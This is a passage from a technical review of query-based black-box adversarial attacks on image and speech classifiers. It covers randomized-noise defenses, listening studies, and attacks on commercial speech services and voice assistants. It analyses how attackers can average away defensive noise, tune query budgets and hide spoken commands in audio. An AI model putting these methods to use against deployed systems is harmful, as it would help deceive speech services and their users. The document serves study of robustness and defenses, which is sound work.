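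The defense cut accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%, so few owners would deploy the version that Alzantot and colleagues attacked. They note that retraining the model on transformed images can avoid such a loss. The classifier's own mistakes cannot explain the attack's 70% success rate, however. If the classifier mislabels 60% of clean images, its wrong answer matches a target chosen at random from the nine wrong classes for less than 7% of images.

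Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target label three times in a row. This precaution is sensible, but it is weaker if the attack repeats the check in every generation, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. A candidate that gets the target label half the time passes one check with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%, and passes at least one of 20 independent checks with probability 1 − 0.875²⁰ = 93%. The median attack ran for about 1,180 generations. Over that many independent checks, even a candidate that gets the target label one time in ten passes at least once with probability 69%.

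The paper does not describe how often the attack made this check, so the 70% may include such lucky passes. The attacker could settle this by submitting the final image another 100 times after the search stops and reporting how often the target label comes back. The standard error of that rate would be at most 5 percentage points. Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the use. An attacker who can resubmit an image has a 75% chance of getting the target label at least once in two tries.

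### What averaging buys

If one query's fitness varies randomly with standard deviation σ, the average of t independent queries has standard deviation σ/√t. Averaging 32 queries reduces the noise by a factor of 5.7, and halving the remaining noise takes 128 queries in total. If one candidate's true fitness is better than another's by σ/2, single queries rank the two correctly 64% of the time, and averages of 32 queries 98% of the time. If the difference is only σ/10, these figures fall to 53% and 66%, and ranking the two correctly 95% of the time takes about 540 queries per candidate.

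Better ranking does not always mean faster progress, because the attacker could have spent the same queries on more generations. Suppose the true fitness of five children has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in one query has a standard deviation of 10. The child with the highest average score is then better than the average child by

1.16 / √(1 + 100/t)

on average, where 1.16 is the advantage of the best of five without noise. The table gives the resulting change in fitness per 1,000 queries if the chosen child replaces its parent. In one case the average child is as good as the parent, and in the other it is worse by 0.3.

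| Queries per child | Average child as good as parent | Average child worse by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23 | −37 |
| 8 | +7.9 | +0.4 |
| 32 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| 100 | +1.6 | +1.0 |

When mutation does no harm on average, querying each child once gives the fastest progress, even though the resulting rankings are barely better than chance. When mutation usually does harm, the attack needs accurate scores to avoid losing progress. In GenAttack, the first case is typical of early generations and the second of later ones, when there is more progress to lose. An attack that queries each candidate once at first and averages more queries as it approaches the target should therefore need fewer queries than one that uses 32 on every candidate throughout.

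### Small random noise on every input

Total variance minimization changes images drastically. Later defenses add so little randomness that ordinary users hardly notice it, but they use it to disrupt the small score differences that query attacks depend on. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel value before classification. This lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy only from 76.13% to 75.47%. It reduced the average success rate of six attacks, three of them score-based, from 87.9% to 10.0% within 20,000 queries and under a limit on Euclidean distance.

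An attacker can try to average the noise away. Byun and colleagues conclude that this does not help when the query budget is the same, but their results support that only for small budgets. They tested HopSkipJump, a decision-only attack, on CIFAR-10, using a majority vote over repeated queries of the same image.

| Total queries | Success, one query per image | Success with majority votes | Queries per vote |
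|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | 5 |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% | 10 |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% | 20 |

The attack gained almost nothing from additional queries after 50,000 without voting, but its success rate kept rising with voting. The noise greatly increased the number of queries the attack needed, but the results do not show that the defense would hold against an attacker with a large query budget.

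Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging noisy scores does not recover the noiseless score, because networks are nonlinear. In their example, the score is the sum of the squared input values. Noise raises the average score by the number of values times the noise variance, or about 15 for 150,528 values and a standard deviation of 0.01. This increase is the same for every candidate, so it does not change their order. More generally, the attacker has no reason to recover the noiseless score, because the deployed model is the noisy one and its average score is a reasonable objective for fooling it.

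Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied the same defense in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found that its strength depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step size. They say earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise because it ignored attackers who take larger steps. With noise and step size both at 0.01, a gradient-estimation attack on CIFAR-10 almost never failed. But larger steps also make gradient estimates less accurate, so the attacker cannot increase the step size indefinitely.

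Their theorem for search attacks gives an upper bound on the probability that noise reverses the comparison between two images. They take the bound's growth with noise as support for the defense, but the actual error rate can stay low while the bound rises. Their experiments are better evidence. They allowed untargeted attacks 10,000 queries per image at ε = 0.05 against a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.02, and varied the number of queries averaged for each score.

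| Attack | Failure rate, 1 query | Failure rate, 5 queries | Failure rate, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 46.7% | 39.6% |
| NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| ECO (Parsimonious) | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% |

Averaging helped four of the five attacks, even though it left them fewer steps within the same query budget. Square probably had queries to spare, since its successful attacks used a mean of only 380 without averaging. Parsimonious got worse with every increase in averaging, and NES, which estimates gradients, got slightly worse with averaging on ImageNet.

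Neither group tested a genetic attack, but the linear model gives a prediction. If every input value has noise of standard deviation ν and all n derivatives have size m, a candidate's fitness varies by νm√n from query to query. GenAttack's mutations make children differ by αεm√(ρn/3). The number of values and the size of the derivatives cancel, which leaves a ratio of

ν / (αε√(ρ/3)).

At GenAttack's CIFAR-10 settings, the denominator, the size of the differences between children, is 0.0065. Noise of 0.01 is 1.5 times that size, and noise of 0.02 is 3.1 times. Selecting the best of five children with a single query each would still bring 54% and 31%, respectively, of the progress made without noise. Early in the search, the noise should therefore slow GenAttack by a factor of two or three but not stop it.

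Noise hinders an attack much more when the attack changes one value at a time. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 0.2 in one value alters the fitness by 0.2m, while noise of 0.01 on all 150,528 values alters it by 3.9m. This may be why SimBA, which tests one direction at a time, fell from 74.4% to 10.0% in Byun and colleagues' experiment.

GenAttack's ImageNet schedule would work poorly against this defense. As its settings fall from their initial values to their minimums, the typical difference between children shrinks sixfold, so the noise becomes six times larger relative to that difference. Noise can also cause the stalls that trigger this reduction. A version for noisy models should keep its mutations large or use more queries per candidate when it stalls.

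Noise alone does not stop attacks that get their search direction from a source other than the target model. Byun and colleagues found it ineffective against Subspace Attack, which uses gradients from substitute models, unless they also trained the target model adversarially. Genetic attacks that start from a substitute's perturbations, like MGAAttack, may have a similar advantage. Qin and colleagues also got better protection by combining the two defenses. Square failed on 49.9% of CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained network, and on 73.0% when they added noise of 0.05 to the network's inputs. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89.48% to 87.40%.

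### Noise in the scores and inside the network

A defender can randomize the model's output rather than its input. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) adds noise to the model's scores and reports that a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01) blocked ZOO and another gradient-estimation attack without affecting the model's performance. ZOO is vulnerable because it divides a score difference by 0.0002, which turns noise of 0.01 in each score into an error of about 70 in the estimated slope. The success rate stayed well below normal even when the attacker averaged repeated queries and doubled the number of iterations. *Output Randomization* (2021) found that a white-box attacker could overcome the defense by averaging as few as 10 to 100 samples, since that attacker computes gradients directly and does not divide the noise by a tiny step.

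GenAttack does not divide by a step size, as finite-difference attacks do, but it takes the logarithm of the target class's score, which is close to zero at the start of a targeted attack. If the true score is 0.0005, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes the observed score negative almost half the time, and the logarithm is then undefined. The attacker has to average scores over repeated queries before taking the logarithm. Distinguishing a score of 0.004 from one of 0.0005 with 95% reliability takes about 44 queries per candidate. The same noise matters much less once the target's score is in the tenths, so this defense is strongest at the beginning of a targeted attack.

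Other defenses distort the scores on purpose. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a standardized benchmark of black-box attacks and defenses, includes the input noise of Qin and colleagues and two defenses called AAA-Linear and AAA-Sine. The AAA defenses adjust the scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction while trying to keep the predicted class the same. Averaging repeated queries cannot remove this distortion because it is the same each time. A genetic algorithm that ranks candidates by these scores would select the wrong parents unless its mutations were large enough to jump past the regions where the scores are misleading.

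*Random Logit Scaling*, a 2026 defense proposal, varies the scale of the raw scores. Suppose the target trails the top class by 6.0 in one candidate and by 5.5 in a better one. Multiplying the first gap by 0.9 and the second by 1.1 gives 5.4 and 6.05, so the worse candidate appears better. The disturbance shrinks with the gap, so it interferes less as the attack approaches success. If one random factor multiplies all the raw scores in a query, an attacker who receives every class's probability could cancel it. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the factor times the difference between the raw scores, so the factor cancels in the ratio of two such differences from the same query. That ratio could serve as a fitness function as long as its denominator is large and changes little.

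In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add random noise to the hidden features that a network computes between input and output. They report better resistance to score-based and decision-only attacks with minimal loss of accuracy, and the defense works on an already trained model. It also makes a genetic algorithm's fitness function noisy, but the amount of noise can vary between candidates. Selection then favours candidates with more variable scores, because they are more likely to get an unusually high one.

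None of these results on altered scores or hidden noise comes from a genetic attack, so the predictions above are based only on arithmetic. A service can also store past queries and block users who submit many nearly identical inputs.

### Random noise against finished speech examples

One experiment combines random noise with a genetic attack, but it tests an easier case than the defenses above. Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system by adding random noise*, used the 2018 genetic attack to make adversarial recordings for a single-word classifier, then added noise to the finished recordings and classified them again. The table shows the results for normally distributed noise.

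| Noise intensity | Recordings classified as the target word | Accuracy on normal recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 11.6% | 93.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 92.6% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 90.8% |

The weakest noise halved the success rate. If the intensities are in units of the 16-bit samples, this noise is small compared with the attack's own changes of up to 255. It probably works because the genetic attack stops at the first success, when the target word scores only slightly higher than the other words and a small disturbance can push it below them again. An attacker could continue the search until the target word leads by a wide margin, but this would take more queries.

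Dong and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones, but by their own figures it at best ties with one of them. Reducing recordings from 16 to 8 bits left 2.8% of attacks successful and gave 92.0% accuracy on normal recordings. Uniform noise at intensity 200 gave the same accuracy and left 4.0% of attacks successful. The 8-bit reduction works particularly well against this attack because it discards the low bits in which the attack hides its noise.

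The attack never queried the classifier with the noise or the 8-bit reduction in place, so it could not adapt to either. GenAttack did query its defended models, and it succeeded on 93% of CIFAR-10 images despite bit-depth reduction. Dong and colleagues did not test a speech attack that searched with either defense in place. Against the 8-bit reduction, such an attack could succeed by making larger changes, which would be easier to hear. Against random noise, it would have to average its scores, as GenAttack did against total variance minimization.

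## Human judgments and commercial services

Alzantot and colleagues tested whether people still hear the original word in recordings made by their single-word attack. They asked 23 listeners to label recordings that had fooled the classifier. The listeners did not know the original word or the target.

The 23 participants labelled 1,500 recordings, about 65 each. Of the labels, 89% matched the original word, 0.6% matched the target and 9.4% matched neither. These figures add up to 99%, and rounding cannot explain all of the missing 1%. Huynh and colleagues report the 89% as a share of participants, but it must be a share of the labels, because no whole number of people out of 23 makes 89%.

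The listeners' errors were not biased towards the target word. Of about 150 wrong labels, only nine named the target, whereas about 17 would have if the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong words. Noise that makes the classifier output "no" therefore does not seem to make a recording sound more like "no" to people.

The study had no control group listening to the unaltered clips, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the noise. Volunteers recorded the Speech Commands clips, and some may be hard to understand even without an attack. The noise accounts for only about three of the 11 points between 89% and a perfect score if listeners mislabel 8% of the unaltered clips, but about ten if they mislabel 1%.

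The listeners also named only the word. A person can recognize "yes" in a clip and still find the hiss behind it strange, which matters if the attacker wants to avoid suspicion.

### Why correlation and ε are poor substitutes for listeners

Taori and colleagues did not run a listening test for their attack on DeepSpeech. They rely on the correlation between the original and altered recordings, and say that people still seem to hear the original phrase. They list their 94.6% as a "similarity score" beside 99.9% for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and 89% for the single-word attack. The first two figures are correlations between waveforms and the third is a share of listeners' labels, so they can't be used to rank the three attacks.

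Correlation depends on the total energy of the noise, regardless of where it falls in the recording. Suppose a five-second recording contains speech and unrelated noise, with average powers of 100 and 1. The correlation is 99.5% whether the noise is spread evenly or packed into a half-second pause. But the noise is much easier to hear in the pause, where its power is 10 and no speech covers it. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, make the same point about the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original recording with that of the noise. People may miss loud noise that blends into the background and notice weak noise concentrated in one place.

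The perturbation bound ε has a different weakness in that it limits each value separately. In the single-word attack, changing one sample by 255 and changing all 16,000 samples by 255 both satisfy the same bound, but the second change has 16,000 times the energy (42 decibels more).

In image attacks, too, measured distance can differ from what people see. Chen, Su and colleagues, who developed the genetic attack POBA-GA, altered 30 pixels of a small picture at nine intensities. They found that the two faintest versions were hard to tell apart, as were the three strongest, but a step in the middle of the range was obvious. Euclidean distance treats equal steps in intensity the same across the whole range, while their measure Z uses an S-shaped curve that gives most weight to the middle. With the settings they chose for human viewers, raising one pixel's change from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.24 to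 Z, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.014.

Chen, Su and colleagues based this curve on their own impression of the nine pictures and report no test with viewers. For the attack itself, they used settings that make the curve steepest at a change of 0.2 instead of 0.58, to separate small perturbations better. POBA-GA therefore minimizes a different measure of size from the one they matched to their impression. Z is also a sum over individual pixels, so the same noise gets the same score on a clear sky as in foliage, where it is harder to see.

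### POBA-GA on Google's cloud platform

Chen, Su and colleagues also tried POBA-GA on an image classifier on Google's cloud platform. They allowed 1,000 queries, or 50 generations of 20 candidates, because real services limit queries. They show the result for one image and give no success rate. A candidate in the starting population apparently already scored 64% for the wrong label, "eggs", and the score rose to 83% by the fiftieth generation. If so, the starting noise alone fooled the service, and the search only increased the confidence in the wrong label and made the perturbation smaller. They also show a few altered face photographs that a recognition model assigned to the wrong person, but they do not name a commercial face service or give a success rate.

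They also tested the attack when a service returns only a label, estimating each candidate's scores by submitting 100 noisy copies and counting the labels. On VGG19, the success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the average number of queries before the first success rose from 536 to 6,276. They describe the increase in queries as roughly hundredfold, but it is about twelvefold.

The increase is suspiciously small. At 100 queries per candidate, 6,276 queries are enough to score only about 63 candidates, little more than the first generation of 50. With access to scores, the average attack took about 11 generations to succeed. If the count includes all the noisy copies, most of the label-only attacks succeeded because the starting noise already fooled the classifier or nearly did, and the genetic search contributed little.

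### An evolution strategy that needs only the transcript

Zheng and colleagues ran a broader trial on commercial speech services. Their attack, Occam, uses only the final transcript, so it is not score-based. It is also not a genetic algorithm in the usual sense, because it keeps one current recording and has no crossover.

Occam starts from the opposite end to GenAttack. The attacker has text-to-speech software say the target command, which the service transcribes correctly, and then moves this recording towards the harmless original:

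1. A binary search of 15 queries finds a point between the two recordings that is near the original but still produces the command.
2. The attack divides the samples into groups. For one group at a time, it adds random noise and a small push towards the original.
3. It keeps the change if the service still returns the command and the recording is now closer to the original.
4. It makes larger random changes to samples where earlier changes succeeded, using a method called covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES).

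Every attack succeeds because the starting recording already produces the command, so the useful result is how much of the added sound remains. Zheng and colleagues attacked ten recordings per service with commands such as "open the door", using 30,000 queries per recording (10,000 on Google). The table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio in decibels; higher values mean less noise.

| Service | Returned a confidence score in 2021 | Occam | CMA-ES without groups | Differential evolution |
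|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 15.33 | 6.11 | 6.52 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 10.74 | 6.60 | 7.35 |
| Alibaba | No | 17.84 | 7.20 | 5.44 |
| Tencent | No | 16.70 | 9.14 | 6.06 |
| iFlytek | No | 11.22 | 6.50 | 6.47 |

The two simpler evolutionary methods left far more noise on every service. Dividing the samples into groups therefore seems to matter, although Occam also adapts its push towards the original and its way of choosing groups during the search. The noise varied widely between commands, with signal-to-noise ratios from 9 to 38 decibels in a test of 60 commands on Alibaba's service.

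Untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries. After 200 queries per recording, CMA-ES without groups produced wrong transcripts on the five services at 27 to 39 decibels, about as quietly as Occam.

Zheng and colleagues also asked 37 volunteers aged 19 to 24 whether each recording sounded normal, noisy, or as if someone was talking. Volunteers who heard talking tried to identify the words. The table averages the ratings over the five services.

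| Attack | Normal | Noisy | Talking | Recognized over half the command on first hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 38% | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| CMA-ES without groups | 5% | 26% | 69% | 35% |
| Differential evolution | 3% | 22% | 74% | 36% |

These ratings make the attacks in the previous table look better than they are. The volunteers heard songs altered using 200,000 queries each, nearly seven times the 30,000 used for most of the noise figures. The study also gives no ratings for the unaltered songs, and some people might call an ordinary song noisy or mistake the singer for the hidden voice.

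In a separate test, 30 listeners noticed the hidden speech more often as the noise grew. At 16 decibels, they reported talking in 26% of ratings and recovered over half the command on first hearing in 3% of attempts. These figures rose to 59% and 14% at 12 decibels, and to 85% and 31% at 8 decibels. Occam averaged about 11 decibels on both Microsoft and iFlytek, which is in the range where listeners reported talking in most ratings.

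These numbers apply only loosely to genetic attacks that start from the original recording. Occam leaves traces of a spoken command, whereas those attacks add random noise, which is less likely to sound like speech. Still, the hybrid attack's recordings had a ratio of only about 9 decibels. Listeners rated Occam's recordings normal only 4% of the time at 8 decibels and 9% of the time at 10, so most people would probably notice noise at that level, even if they heard no command.

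### Scores, prices and query limits

When Zheng and colleagues attacked commercial services in 2021, Google's and Microsoft's returned confidence scores, and the other three returned only a transcript. Providers can change what their services return at any time. Zheng and colleagues argue that providers have little reason to keep returning scores, since ordinary users hardly need them.

The hybrid attack on DeepSpeech also requires much more than a confidence score. The score rates the transcript that the service returned, but the attack needs the probability of a different phrase chosen by the attacker. As long as the service returns "and you know it", its confidence in those words gives almost no information about how close the recording is to being transcribed as "hello world".

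Coarse scores can also hinder these attacks. Microsoft's speaker recognition service reported only low, normal or high confidence. A service that rounds scores to two decimal places would often return 0.00 for every candidate early in a targeted attack, so GenAttack could not rank them.

An attack that needs more queries takes more money and time. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 calls, GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries on ImageNet would cost $11, one Occam attack $30, and a hybrid attack that ran for all 3,000 generations up to $300. Many speech services charge by audio length instead. For a five-second clip, 30,000 queries add up to 42 hours of audio and 300,000 queries to 417 hours. These costs might not deter someone who needs one recording, but Occam's test of 60 commands took 1.8 million queries.

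A limit on the query rate slows some of these attacks more than others. At an assumed limit of 100 queries a minute, the median GenAttack run takes just under two hours and the longest hybrid attack takes 50 hours. Without a limit, a genetic algorithm can submit a whole generation at once, so 300,000 queries in 3,000 generations take only 3,000 rounds of waiting. Occam has to wait for each answer before choosing the next change, so its 30,000 queries take nearly 30,000 rounds.

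Sending this many queries also makes an attack easier to notice, because the attacker needs an account and submits thousands of nearly identical recordings. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* that evolutionary attacks still need too many queries, and that attacks using a trained substitute model are easy to detect because they need tens of thousands of queries.

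The hybrid attack also did worse when Zheng and colleagues ran it on DeepSpeech, succeeding on three of 30 recordings, compared with 35 of 100 in the original study. They stopped after 200,000 queries, or 100,000 for songs, while the original study allowed up to 300,000. If they used the same commands as on the commercial services, their targets were also mostly longer than the original two-word phrases.

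### Playing the recordings through a loudspeaker

All of the genetic and evolutionary results above come from files sent directly to a model or service. Zhan and colleagues distinguish such attacks from those that play a recording aloud for a microphone to pick up. Playback adds echo and background noise that differ each time. A recording that works once in 100 plays and one that works ten times in 100 can both count as successes, so a success rate should come with the number of attempts.

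Alzantot and colleagues left tests of playback for later work. Taori and colleagues motivated their attack with a television advertisement that makes Amazon's Alexa order headphones, which would require playback, but they reported results only for files. Zheng and colleagues also tested Occam only on files.

Zheng and colleagues' loudspeaker results come from NI-Occam, a separate attack from Occam that uses gradients from Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer, and sends no queries to the target. They played ten recordings to each of five voice assistants in a quiet room, from a portable speaker about 15 centimetres away. The attack succeeded within three attempts in 26 of the 50 trials, compared with ten when they simply mixed the spoken command into the original audio. At 50 centimetres in a noisy café, NI-Occam's success rate against Siri and Amazon Echo fell to 20%.

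Occam's recordings would probably do worse, because even slight processing of the file stops most of them from working. Smoothing each sample with its immediate neighbours left two of ten working on Alibaba's service. Reducing the recordings to 12,000 samples per second and converting them back left none. This resampling discards everything above 6 kHz, so it would also remove any noise that the hybrid attack had kept in its intended band above 7 kHz.

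An attacker could play each candidate recording through a loudspeaker during the search, so that only recordings that still work after playback score well. But each query would then take as long as the clip, and random effects of the room would require repeated plays. With a five-second clip, 300,000 queries would take over 17 days, even with one play per query.
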